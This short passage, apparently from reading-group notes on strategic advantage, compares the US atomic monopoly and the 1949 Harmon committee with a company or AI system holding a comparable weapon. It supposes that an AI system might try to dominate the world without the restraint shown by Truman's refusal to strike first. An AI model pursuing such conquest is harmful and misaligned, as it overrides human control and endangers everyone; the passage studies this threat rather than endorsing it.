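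The attacker's size also matters. In the reading group, Grace pointed out that even if the United States could have dominated the world with the bomb, a small group would have found it much harder, because the United States was already a large fraction of the world. A company or an AI system with a comparable weapon might lack the factories to produce it in quantity or the soldiers to occupy what it conquered. But an AI system might also be free of the restraints that Bostrom attributes to human governments, including Truman's refusal to strike first.

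The Americans also had four years to count bombs, test crews and argue. Harmon's committee took more than six months to report, and the Joint Chiefs revised their covering memorandum to the defence secretary in late July 1949, a month before the first Soviet test. A government with only a six-month lead might have to decide whether to attack before it had an estimate like the committee's.
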